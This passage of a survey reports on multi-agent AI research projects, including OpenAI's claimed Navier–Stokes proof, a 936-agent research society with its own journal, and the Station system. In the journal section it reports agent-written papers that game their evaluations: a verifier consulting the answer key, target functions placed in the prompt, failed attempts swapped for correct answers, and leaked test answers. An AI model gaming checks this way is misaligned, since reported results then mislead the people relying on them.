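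Each agent investigated the effects of disabling one gene and searched the scientific literature for an explanation. The researchers then combined the reports into what they call a "reasoning atlas". The whole analysis took 32 minutes. PerturbAI estimates that people working through the genes one at a time would have needed several months to a year, but no human team did the work for comparison.

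One lead concerns DCTN1, a gene linked to a rare disease with symptoms like those of Parkinson's. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* that disabling the gene increased the activity of genes that produce cholesterol. The agents connected this with earlier research in which cells that could not transport cholesterol properly made more of it. Another lead concerns Tsc1 and Tsc2, two genes that work together to regulate cell growth. Disabling them had different effects on certain neurons in the cerebellum, a brain region involved in coordination. Both leads are hypotheses for laboratories to test.

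Unlike most projects of this size, the study compared the group of agents with a single agent. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 联合研究机构部署数千个 AI 智能体* (2026), biologists compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which system had written them. They preferred the group's report in 75% of their judgments and the single agent's in 16.7%, and called the rest a tie. In the largest test, the group cited more than 700 publications and the single agent 11. The study had not been peer reviewed.

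The comparison supports dividing the work, but it provides little evidence about discussion, because the agents worked on separate genes and their reports were combined only at the end. Neither Tom's Guide nor IT之家 reports that the single agent had the same computing budget as the team. The experts' preferences also don't measure whether the conclusions were correct, as another IT之家 article, *OpenAI 联手 PerturbAI*, points out.

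A fairer test would have one agent work through the genes one at a time, starting each with an empty context window and saving a report before moving on. With about 2,000 genes at no more than 32 minutes each, it would finish within about six weeks. Its reports should be about as good as the group's, since no agent in the group needed another's findings to write its report. If so, the group's main advantage is speed, which could still be valuable to a laboratory deciding what to test next.

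### Zeros of the zeta function

Teams of agents have also produced results in mathematics. In August 2026, a system with about 60 sub-agents produced a result on the Riemann zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, this function is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …,

and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. The places where the extended function equals zero contain detailed information about how the prime numbers are distributed. Some of these zeros are easy to find. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the others lie on the critical line, where the real part of s is 1/2.

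Nobody has proved this, but mathematicians have shown that at least a certain share of the zeros lie on the line. The share is the fraction of zeros up to a given height that lie on the line, in the limit as the height grows. Norman Levinson proved in 1974 that it is more than a third, and Brian Conrey raised this to two-fifths in 1989. By 2020 the figure was about 42%. The August result raised it to more than 66%, a much larger step than any since Levinson's. Even a share of 100% would not prove the Riemann hypothesis, because there could still be infinitely many zeros off the line if their share of the total shrank to zero as the height grew.

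The number of sub-agents doesn't show how much they needed each other. Sixty sub-agents can each try a different approach, and one good approach may be enough. Discussion would deserve more of the credit if the proof combined steps that different sub-agents had found, or if one sub-agent had repaired an argument that another had abandoned.

### Which Navier–Stokes problem the agents solved

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a much more famous result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density, they are

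∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f and ∇·u = 0,

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force, with the density set to one. The first equation is Newton's second law for a fluid, and the second says that the fluid does not compress. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether smooth motion in three dimensions can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars.

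The official problem consists of four statements, and a proof of any one of them solves it.

| Statement | Space | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite in all directions | None | Motion always stays smooth |
| B | Repeating in all directions | None | Motion always stays smooth |
| C | Infinite in all directions | Smooth force allowed | Motion can break down |
| D | Repeating in all directions | Smooth force allowed | Motion can break down |

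OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove statements C and D of the problem. In the solution, the fluid begins at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. It forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, spinning faster as it shrinks, while its total energy stays finite. At the singularity, some terms of the equations become infinitely large, but they cancel so precisely that the force remains smooth.

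If the proof is correct, it is a complete answer to the official problem, because the Clay Institute's formulation allows a smooth force in C and D. It does not refute A or B, which both concern a fluid with no outside force. Whether such a fluid can develop a singularity is still open.

### How 10,000 agents worked on it

OpenAI began the project on September 1, after hearing rumors that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It set a new, unreleased model to work on all the open ones and on several other problems. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups of different sizes, and agents could message only others in their own group. It gave different groups different versions of each problem, so some tried to prove A or B while others tried to prove C or D.

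Some groups worked on easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations with the viscosity ν set to zero. Nearly 100 agents worked together for about 50 hours and produced a proof that a fluid without viscosity can develop a singularity with no outside force. This success persuaded OpenAI's researchers to concentrate on Navier–Stokes, so they moved agents from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof as part of their instructions.

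The researchers encouraged groups to try different approaches. Later, they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them in new instructions for the others. The group that found the Navier–Stokes proof had received such instructions. It had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

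The Navier–Stokes work took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. If 10,000 agents did most of it, each sent an average of 270 messages and wrote 13 million tokens. That is one message for every 48,000 tokens, which is about the length of a short novel. The averages may hide large differences, but they suggest that agents spent most of their effort working alone.

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, estimated that the computation cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens for all the problems together would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The internal model's real cost may be quite different.

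Exchange between the agents could have helped in several ways. Agents in a group could build on one another's partial results, Codex carried ideas between groups, and the Euler proof gave every Navier–Stokes agent a solved problem to learn from. The Euler proof also influenced the people in charge, who might otherwise have left most of the agents on other problems.

It is harder to judge how much the Euler proof helped with the mathematics of the Navier–Stokes proof. The Euler proof concerns a fluid with no outside force, while the Navier–Stokes proof depends on one. Scientific American reports that the Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to one that two mathematicians outside OpenAI had been using, and that Bubeck described the Euler proof as using totally different means from theirs. The agents may have used a smaller technique from the Euler proof within another approach, but OpenAI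 does not describe which ideas moved between problems or groups.

OpenAI reports no run by one agent with the same budget, which would hardly be practical, since an agent writing 100 tokens per second would need 41 years to write 130 billion tokens. A better baseline would be 10,000 agents with the same model and initial instructions but no way to send messages, and OpenAI doesn't report such a run either. If each isolated agent had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a proof, at least one would probably succeed. But they would probably all fail if the proof needs several discoveries that no single agent is likely to make in 88 hours.

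This test would take fewer agent-hours on the Euler problem, which took only about 5,000. Researchers could give the problem to 100 agents that communicate and 100 that do not, and repeat the experiment several times. They would have to use a model trained before September 2026 and keep the published proofs out of its reach. They would also need to use the same model throughout, whereas OpenAI switched its agents to a better-trained version partway through.

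### The dispute over credit

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been working on related problems with the help of several AI models. On the night before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster announced that they had solved the forced Euler problem. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* explains that they found a singularity in a fluid without viscosity when an outside force pushes on it. There were therefore three different results:

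| Result | Viscosity | Outside force | Who announced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Euler | No | Yes | Buckmaster and Alpöge |
| Unforced Euler | No | No | OpenAI |
| Forced Navier–Stokes | Yes | Yes | OpenAI |

Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had learned of his and Alpöge's progress and then adopted their method. Bubeck denied this. OpenAI acknowledges that rumors about the pair's work prompted its project, and it recognizes their priority on forced Euler. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before publication. But Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's products, and the company cannot rule out that anonymized data from their use helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the wider concern about whether researchers can safely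 use the leading AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries.

Both sides also relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. According to Quanta Magazine, they built solutions from infinitely many layers, each of which behaved well by itself but which together produced a singularity. The force needed to sustain the combined motion was not smooth, so their solutions did not meet the conditions of the Millennium problem. The remaining step was to arrange the layers so that the force stayed smooth.

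The agents seem to have completed, rather than invented, a strategy that people had spent years developing, which is still a major achievement. Even looking for a breakdown with an outside force was one of the options that OpenAI gave them. If Buckmaster's suspicion were correct, some of the crucial information would also have come from outside the group, and the messages between agents would deserve less credit. Nothing published so far shows whether the suspicion is correct.

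### Where independent review stands

At the time of the announcement, nobody outside OpenAI had verified the proof and the Clay Institute had not accepted it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. The Lean check gives good reason to think the steps of the proof are valid, but people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the official problem.

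Two weeks later, mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned little from it, NPR reports in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). The manuscript is 166 pages and very dense. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his own research, said "the paper is not written for humans". He thinks it could advance the field after serious rewriting.

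By then, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, had signed a statement criticizing "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. OpenAI responded by setting up an independent advisory group to help review and publish new results. Martin Hairer, one of the medalists who signed, joined the group. It will not advise OpenAI on how fast to pursue new mathematics.

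As of December 2026, the proof has passed a machine check and mathematicians are provisionally confident in it. It cannot be an officially accepted solution yet, because the Clay Institute considers a solution for the prize only after it has appeared in a recognized publication and then withstood two years of scrutiny. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the money.

### Hundreds of manuscripts and a public arena

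On October 6, OpenAI published 722 more mathematical manuscripts from the same unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many come with Lean proofs, and the company warns that the others could contain errors. One result enlarges the region in which the zeta function is known to have no zeros. Another is a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium problem in geometry, for a family of shapes called CM abelian varieties.

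The release makes the problem of review much larger, since even one long proof can occupy specialists for months. It could also help measure what collaboration adds. Navier–Stokes is a single success that could owe a lot to luck, but hundreds of problems would allow a fair count. Researchers could attempt each problem with and without collaboration, using equal compute, and count the correct Lean proofs from each approach, since the number of manuscripts doesn't show whether collaboration helped.

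On EinsteinArena, a platform from Stanford researchers and the company Together AI, agents from different owners compete for the best score on open mathematical problems. People choose the problems and write programs that check proposed solutions automatically. The agents can read earlier solutions and discuss their ideas publicly. By April 2026, they had found new best solutions to 11 open problems, according to Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026).

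The best-known of these is the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The answer is 12 in three dimensions but unknown in 11. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found an 11-dimensional arrangement of 593 spheres in 2025, and the agents on EinsteinArena raised this to 604. A computer can check the result by measuring the distance between every pair of spheres, so nobody has to trust the agents. The check doesn't rule out a better arrangement.

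An agent that starts from another's record benefits from exchange because it doesn't have to repeat the search that produced the record. But a single agent that saved its own best solutions would get some of the same benefit. Agents with different owners may add something else, since they can use different models and programs and so get stuck in different places, which is a condition of Hong and Page's theorem. The platform's automatic checks meet another condition by letting every agent recognize an improvement.

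People still guide some of these agents closely. In *Human-AI Collaboration on Open Math Problems* (2026), a participant describes directing a team of agents on a problem about how strongly a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself. Within a few days, they had beaten the results of AlphaEvolve and many later papers. The gain may have come from the platform's shared record, the exchange within the team or the person directing it. To separate these, one could give a single agent the same public solutions, number of attempts and human advice, and see whether it reached the same score.

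## Research communities in which agents choose the questions

A research community is self-directed if people set at most a theme, and the agents decide which questions are worth studying, publish their findings, criticize each other's work and build on it. EinsteinArena has most of these features, but people pick its problems and a program scores the answers. Even in a self-directed community, people influence the choice of questions because they choose the models and pay for the computation. An agent with a small budget can't investigate questions that need a large experiment.

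### Shared archives and social networks

Scientists post papers on preprint servers before peer review so that others can use them early. AgentRxiv, which appeared in 2025, is a preprint server where AI agents can upload reports and look up earlier ones. Its developers asked groups of agents to invent better ways of prompting a language model to reason. Agents with access to their own earlier reports raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 11.4% relative to the starting level, equivalent to a rise from 70% to about 78%. Agents without this access improved less.

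The 11.4% improvement is measured from the starting level, so it includes whatever the agents would have achieved without the archive. AgentRxiv is also only partly self-directed, since people chose the goal and a test score measured progress towards it.

Two networks launched in 2026 leave more open. One is Agent4Science, which its developers call a "moltbook" for AI scientists, after Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. But people configure and direct the agents, according to the UChicago Data Science Institute. The similarly named Agents4Science is a conference. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) explains that people took part as co-authors and co-reviewers.

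The other network is ClawInstitute, which Zitnik Lab's *Claw Institute* (2026) describes as a research exchange where agents publish ideas, challenge claims and use scientific tools. A feature called a "heartbeat" keeps the agents working around the clock without supervision, according to the Kempner Institute's *Kempner Researchers Create Social Network for “AI Scientists” to Collaborate*. The developers are looking for ways to test the agents' hypotheses in real laboratories.

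Ada Fang, who leads the project, says in a Harvard article that most AI scientists had previously worked alone or in very small groups. She compares the network to Einstein's conversations with the logician Kurt Gödel on their walks home. The comparison is weaker for agents that run on the same model, because Einstein and Gödel had spent their careers on different subjects.

### A community of 936 agents

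*A Society of AI Scientists* (2026), by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, reports a much larger experiment that ran for 12 weeks, from August to November 2026. It connected 936 agents from 35 laboratories through a shared preprint server and chat rooms. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) explains that the project started with one laboratory, then grew to five and later to 35. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

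People in each laboratory set the hardware, budget and broad topic, but they were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. The laboratories reported their own interventions, and nobody has fully verified those reports, according to Soha's Vietnamese news article *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*. The study had not been peer reviewed when the article appeared.

The agents chose their own hypotheses, designs and analyses. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that each agent typically took a single study from literature review to publication. Together they published 936 studies. Common subjects were how to train language models after their initial training, what happens inside them, and how agents do research. Most experiments used models with no more than 14 billion parameters, so other agents could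 rerun the code. The agents also kept a record linking 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,000 per study, to the files that produced them.

The community's agents exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms, or roughly ten messages per agent over 12 weeks. The agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem sent an average of 270 each in less than four days. The community was therefore more like a scientific field, where researchers work separately and correspond occasionally, than a team with one project.

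### Corrections and negative results

In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents made a total of 32 public corrections to their own claims before publication. One agent began a message with "IMPORTANT CORRECTION TO MY OWN HEADLINE" and said it was not waiting until the end of the study to share the news. Maier says these corrections often came within hours of the original claim. Correcting a mistake early, rather than after publication, may keep other agents from building on it.

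The agents also published many negative results. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited them just as often. This is close to what Bolton and Williams hoped a network of AI scientists would do.

But the agents often misunderstood what their negative results meant. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported such results, they treated the lack of a statistically significant effect as proof that there was no effect. Suppose a new method solves 33 of 50 problems and the old one solves 30 of another 50. The difference is six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −13 to +25. The new method may be no better than the old one or it may be much better, and finding out would require a larger test. An archive full of results misinterpreted in this way could discourage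 later agents from trying ideas that work.

Agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. In one case, the service running a model rejected thousands of requests because they came too fast, and the agents plotted these errors as a "collapse" of the model's ability to improve itself. The record of reported numbers could not have prevented this. Agents audited headline findings by recalculating them from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested, but a correct calculation doesn't show that the experiment measured what the agent thought it did.

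### The agents' journal and its referees

In the last week, one laboratory founded the *Journal of Agent Research*, with agents as authors, editors and referees. The journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Its tests suggest that even dozens of reviews per paper, which a journal could afford at that price, would be worth little if the referees read only the text.

In one test, the referees read 16 drafts with a known flaw and 16 corrected versions that described the limitation. They caught the flaw in 11 of the flawed drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected ones, so they could not distinguish an author who admitted the weakness from one who hid it. If half of all submissions had such a flaw, a paper that drew the objection would be flawed 11 times out of 21, or 52% of the time, which is barely more often than a paper picked at random.

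Reading the code worked much better. When the laboratory ran out of credit and the referees stopped, the agent that served as editor examined the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes, it found a serious problem in each. In one, a program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. Another asked a model to discover certain functions but listed them in the prompt. In the third, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

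The editor posted a warning, and 100 seconds later another agent checked its own submission, found that the answers had leaked into the test, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. The editor's warning clearly changed what the other agent did, although a rule requiring every author to check for leaks might have had the same effect.

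A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. Referees who read only text could therefore suggest what to test, and their major criticisms were more than twice as likely as their minor ones to overturn the conclusion. But they could not tell which criticisms were right. Several criticisms may concern the same paper, so these figures don't mean that half of the papers were wrong.

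Ahmad and colleagues also tested 21 configurations of text-only judges on papers whose words they had scrambled. Any judge that follows an argument should detect the scrambling, but all 21 failed. More judges would not necessarily have helped, because many agents ran on the same families of models and shared blind spots.

### Rigor and novelty

Ahmad and colleagues compared 202 of the agents' studies with similar human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models scored the full texts without knowing who had written them. The Russian news article *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) gives these average scores out of ten:

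| Criterion | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Claims match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Experimental rigor | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replicating results. Studies from the other 34 laboratories scored slightly below the human preprints, though the difference was not statistically significant. A single laboratory can easily raise an average this way. For example, if half the sampled studies came from one laboratory and scored two points above the human preprints, while the rest scored the same as the preprints, the agents' average would be one point higher than the humans'.

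All 35 laboratories could use the server and the chat rooms, so access to the community does not explain why only one did better. That laboratory's procedure is a more likely cause, and an agent working alone might benefit from it too. Since nobody assigned procedures to laboratories at random, differences in topics, models or budgets could also have contributed.

The scores themselves are doubtful because the Gemini judges read only text, and the study's own tests give good reason to distrust such judges. A paper with cautious wording and detailed methods may look rigorous even if its code contains the kind of mistake that the journal's editor found.

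A second comparison relied less on overall impressions. Ahmad and colleagues looked at continual learning, which means training a model on new tasks without making it forget old ones. This was the agents' largest research area, with 125 core studies. The comparison group was 166 papers that major conferences accepted in 2025 and 2026.

About 90% of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. Of the human papers, 76% proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11% of the agents' studies. Agents usually diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves and stopped there. Even when agents and humans asked the same question, only the humans turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use.

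This comparison exaggerates the difference between agents and humans in general. Conferences select papers partly for novelty, while the agents' sample included every study they published. The community also rewarded negative results, which often introduce nothing new. A fairer comparison would use unselected human preprints and count new concepts in the same way. Still, selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if a conference had accepted only a quarter of the agents' studies, including every one with a new concept, about 80% of the accepted papers would have introduced one.

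Without direction from people, the agents tended to study small public models and slightly change existing tests. Their hardware and budgets may have encouraged this, since small models are cheap to run. The tendency also fits the evidence that models propose similar hypotheses when they read the same papers.

### Whether the studies built on each other

The case for research communities depends on results accumulating, which should show in the citations. If paper C cites B, and B cites A, they form a chain of two citations. In a cumulative field, chains grow long because each paper needs the one before. Some chains would form even if authors picked earlier papers at random. Maier reports that the agents' chains were not longer than random citation would produce. Soha reports that agents also preferred to cite papers from their own group.

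Citations are an imperfect measure, since an agent can reuse another's script without citing it, and 12 weeks is a short time for a field to develop. The result still counts against the strongest claims for the community, because fast publication was supposed to let agents build on each other's work much sooner than people can.

In separate controlled trials, agents that saw each other's scores converged on an early leader and explored less. This could help on EinsteinArena, where the only aim is to improve the best known solution. It is more harmful when nobody knows which question matters, because the first approach to score well may just be the easiest to measure.

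Ahmad and colleagues conclude that interaction between agents was not enough by itself to make the research rigorous. They could test whether it helped at all by running the same agents, with the same budgets and procedures, both with and without access to each other's papers and messages.

### Rediscovering withheld findings

Du and Chung's Station is a much smaller community, with six agents and a main question that people supply. The project tests whether agents can choose good questions. Agents without a clear measure of progress often study what is easy to measure instead of what matters. Du and Chung call this the streetlight effect, after the person who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

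Station has several rules to preserve variety. A new agent works alone for its first 20 steps, with no access to the community's papers or messages. It can stay for at most 150 steps, and a successor running on the same model may inherit its private notes. A reviewer agent decides whether each submitted paper enters the archive.

Du and Chung added two mechanisms to keep agents working on difficult questions. The first is a Supervisor, an agent that approves each research proposal and keeps its author on the topic for at least 60 steps. The Supervisor is not allowed to suggest topics, run experiments or publish papers. The second is Meta Reflection. Every 50 steps, each agent stops to assess its work as an outside human expert would, answering questions such as whether the work is new or whether the agent gave up on an idea too soon. GPT-5.5 writes these assessments even for agents that normally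 run on another model.

Du and Chung evaluated the system with a rediscovery test, which gives agents a known paper's question without its results and counts how many of the findings they recover. They chose three papers that a leading machine-learning conference had selected for talks. Before any runs, they divided each paper's main findings into 10 to 12 items. An item counted only if the agents' final report stated the finding and gave evidence for it. GPT-5.5 scored the reports. One of the original authors checked six of them without knowing which system had written them, and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 64 of 66 judgments.

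The first paper was about the box-pushing program and its plans. The second was about whether a language model's outputs follow a simple pattern, so that its answers in one context can be used to predict those in another. The third was about how recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, retain and lose information. Du and Chung compared Station with two other systems. In OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2, a root agent delegates work to other agents. In AI Scientist-v2, a central program searches through a tree of possible experiments.

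| Paper | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 with three different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans in the puzzle-player | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Patterns in model outputs | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| Memory in recurrent networks | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

Some of the models might have seen the papers in training, since the puzzle paper came out in April 2025 and the most recent training data of any of the models dates from January 2026. But the other systems used models from the same three companies and recovered far less, so memory alone doesn't explain Station's lead. Chung, one of Station's designers, also co-wrote the puzzle paper and so knew the answers. This is a reason to give that task less weight, though Station also led by a wide margin on the other two.

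### Whether Station had more computation

Du and Chung gave every system at least as much time for running experiments as Station used on average. They did not match the number of tokens, which differed greatly between systems. The table shows output tokens per run, in millions.

| Paper | Station, 100 steps | Station, 300 steps | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans in the puzzle-player | 3.2–3.5 | 7.5–9.0 | 3.3–4.3 | 5.3–10.8 |
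| Patterns in model outputs | 2.5–4.0 | 5.8–11.0 | 3.2–4.3 | 7.8–48.6 |
| Memory in recurrent networks | 2.8–2.9 | 6.5–7.7 | 1.8–2.3 | 31.5–60.7 |

Extra output tokens cannot explain Station's lead. In full runs, Station wrote about two to three times as many tokens as Codex, but it had recovered 61.2% of the findings after only 100 steps. By then it had written about as many tokens as Codex on the first two papers and somewhat more on the third. AI Scientist-v2 often wrote far more and recovered much less.

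The result still doesn't show that several agents are better than one. Codex Multiagent-v2 is itself a group of agents, and it used only GPT models, while Station combined three model families. The systems also had different instructions and ways of working. For these reasons, Du and Chung do not attribute the gain to decentralization. A more informative test would give one agent the same tools, instructions to reflect and number of tokens as Station, and let it switch between the three model families.

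### What the Supervisor and reflection added

When Du and Chung removed both the Supervisor and Meta Reflection, recovery on the puzzle paper fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. It fell most for experiments that changed the program's internal plans to see whether its moves changed too. These experiments require first finding where the plans are stored, so agents that switched topics early often never reached them. The average project lasted 67.0 steps with the two mechanisms and 55.5 without them.

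In one case, an agent had been studying how the puzzle-player keeps track of walls, which never move and have little to do with planning. After a reflection, it applied the same method to the boxes and learned more about the player's plans. Of all reflections, 71.7% led to experiments that deepened or checked the current line of work. Agents might have done the same without reflecting, so this figure needs to be compared with the rate for agents that didn't reflect.

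The test removed both mechanisms together, so it can't show which of them mattered, and it covered only one paper and three runs. Meta Reflection also gave every agent advice from GPT-5.5, so some of the benefit may come from a second model's opinion. Even without the two mechanisms, Station was far ahead of the best competitor's 19.2%, and they account for only about a third of its full lead.

Giving agents 300 steps instead of 100 raised average recovery by only 1.5 points, which is within the margin of error. Recovery fell from 25.9% to 7.4% on the question of how some recurrent networks suddenly drop outdated information, although the results varied widely between runs. Agents preferred improving the networks' memory, where a score showed their progress, to explaining how the networks forget.

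They also missed some of the deeper findings on the other papers. For example, they never discovered that the puzzle-player plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. Some agents proposed questions outside the original paper, so Du and Chung asked one of its authors to rate 24 of them. The author gave 75% of the proposals only 1 or 2 points out of 5, because they dealt with minor details.

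### New findings from Station

A rediscovery test gives no credit for findings that the original authors missed, so Du and Chung also ran Station on two questions without a reference paper and looked through the results for anything interesting.

One question was about subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. For instance, a model trained on number sequences written by a model that prefers cats may come to prefer cats itself. The researchers trained models through a small add-on to their weights. The agents found that the preference carried over less well if the add-on was too large, and that limiting the add-on to early layers restored the effect. With one large add-on, 4.4% of answers favored cats when the add-on covered all layers, compared with 30.2% when it covered only the early ones. Du and Chung then confirmed the pattern with four other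 animals.

As far as they know, the repair is new. The agents' observation about size matched one in a paper that human researchers published after the models' training data ended. But Lawrence Feng later found that the effect of size disappears with enough data and a suitable learning rate, so the agents and the human researchers may both have drawn too general a conclusion.

The second question was why models that read images describe things that aren't there. The agents proposed halving the output of part of the last two layers while the model reads the prompt. On their 40 examples, correct answers rose from 28 to 35, a gain of 17.5 percentage points. When Du and Chung tested the same model on 1,000 new examples, the gain was 0.8 points, though another model gained 12.7. The idea seems to work, but its effect on the first model was much smaller than the first test suggested. People made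 the final selection in both projects, so Station has not shown that agents can recognize their own best discoveries.

### Swarms with only a scope

Gusev and Bernal Neira, two researchers at Purdue University, gave their agents even less direction. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes how they gave groups of coding agents a scope, a collection of papers, ordinary research software and an instruction to keep making useful progress, but no scientific ideas. The scopes ranged from one topic in quantum computing to a whole field of optimization.

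The agents started further agents as needed, and thousands took part across all the runs. A new agent with no memory of the work had to review every result. The agents also checked results by proof or a separate calculation where possible. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI reviewed each other's work.

Four subscriptions together cost $800 a month. At the public price per token, the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000. The agents produced material for 45 potential papers in five areas of theory, including 22 complete drafts. They also proposed eight experimental programs in catalysis, which nobody has carried out. The drafts and supporting documents fill about 1,700 pages. Gusev and Bernal Neira roughly estimate that turning results into papers took more tokens than finding the results.

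Most of the drafts make modest claims, such as replacing a general mathematical bound with an exact one for certain cases. A few are more ambitious, including one that would disprove a published conjecture about a method for simplifying optimization problems and another that would settle three conjectures.

Gusev and Bernal Neira have checked only part of this output themselves and found no major scientific error in that part. They estimate that a full review would take months. Some results have Lean proofs, but the two researchers had not yet checked whether the statements in Lean match the claims in the drafts.

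Finding no major errors in some of the papers is weak evidence that the rest have none. If they had picked ten of the 45 potential papers at random to check, and ten of the 45 contained a major error, they would still have had about a 6% chance of picking none of the flawed ones. Their conclusion that agents can already do a large part of routine theoretical research is plausible for fields where proofs and calculations can settle most questions. But to support it, they need to count how many papers are correct and new, not just how many drafts the agents produced.

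### How much organization agents need

Gusev and Bernal Neira had spent months building research tools in which people chose directions and approved each step. They came to believe that this structure mostly held the agents back. Once they removed it, the agents produced results within a day. They see this as an example of computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", which is that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat carefully designed ones.

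This need not contradict Station, where agents recovered fewer findings after Du and Chung removed some of the rules, because the two projects removed different things. The Purdue researchers mainly removed themselves, so agents no longer had to wait for a person to read and approve their work. They kept compulsory review by new agents, instructions to save negative results and, for papers, repeated rounds with five reviewers. Station's Supervisor is another agent, so it doesn't make the community wait for people, and it may not choose the topics.

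The two projects also judged success differently. Agents can produce more work with fewer obvious errors when they are free to move on from a difficult problem, but they may need to stay with it to find a deep explanation. Station's evidence on structure is stronger because Du and Chung compared versions of the same system, while Gusev and Bernal Neira changed the tools, the supervision and some of the models together. However, Du and Chung's comparison covered only one paper.

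*A Society of Researchers* proposes a competition for grants of computing power, which would add much more organization than Station has. It cites a 1990 paper by the philosopher Philip Kitcher on how scientists divide themselves among rival approaches. Kitcher argued that a community can do better if some members work on an approach that looks less promising, and that competition for credit can lead them to do so.

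Suppose 100 agents can choose between two approaches. Approach A has a 60% chance of success if at least 50 agents work on it. Approach B has a 40% chance with at least 50 agents, and proportionally less with fewer. If all the agents choose A because it looks better, the community has a 60% chance of success. If they split evenly and the two approaches fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.4 × 0.6, or 76%.

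Suppose that each successful approach earns one unit of credit, which its agents share equally. With everyone on A, each agent expects 0.6/100, or 0.006 units. An agent that moves to B expects 0.4/50, or 0.008, so agents have a reason to move. That reason disappears once 25 have moved, because the remaining 75 then also expect 0.6/75, or 0.008. The community succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.8, or 68%. This is higher than with everyone working on A, but lower than a planner who knew all the probabilities could achieve.

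Such incentives might reduce the crowding seen in Ahmad and colleagues' trials. But agents have no careers and mostly follow their instructions, so they may not respond to shared credit as Kitcher's scientists do. A program could get the same division of labor by assigning 50 agents to each approach, as OpenAI did when it gave its Navier–Stokes groups opposite statements to prove. Incentives would be more useful when nobody knows in advance what the approaches are.

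Grants of computing power also depend on reviewers, and agents who read only the text of a proposal or an earlier paper may reward whoever describes the work best. The tests at the *Journal of Agent Research* suggest a safeguard, which is to do a small run of the code before deciding on a large grant. That would work for computational research but be less useful for a new concept or a philosophical argument, which may have no code to run.

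## What models do in conversation without a task

Even the least supervised research communities had a theme or a scope. In an open-ended conversation, which has neither, models may develop an idea, wander or settle into a fixed pattern.

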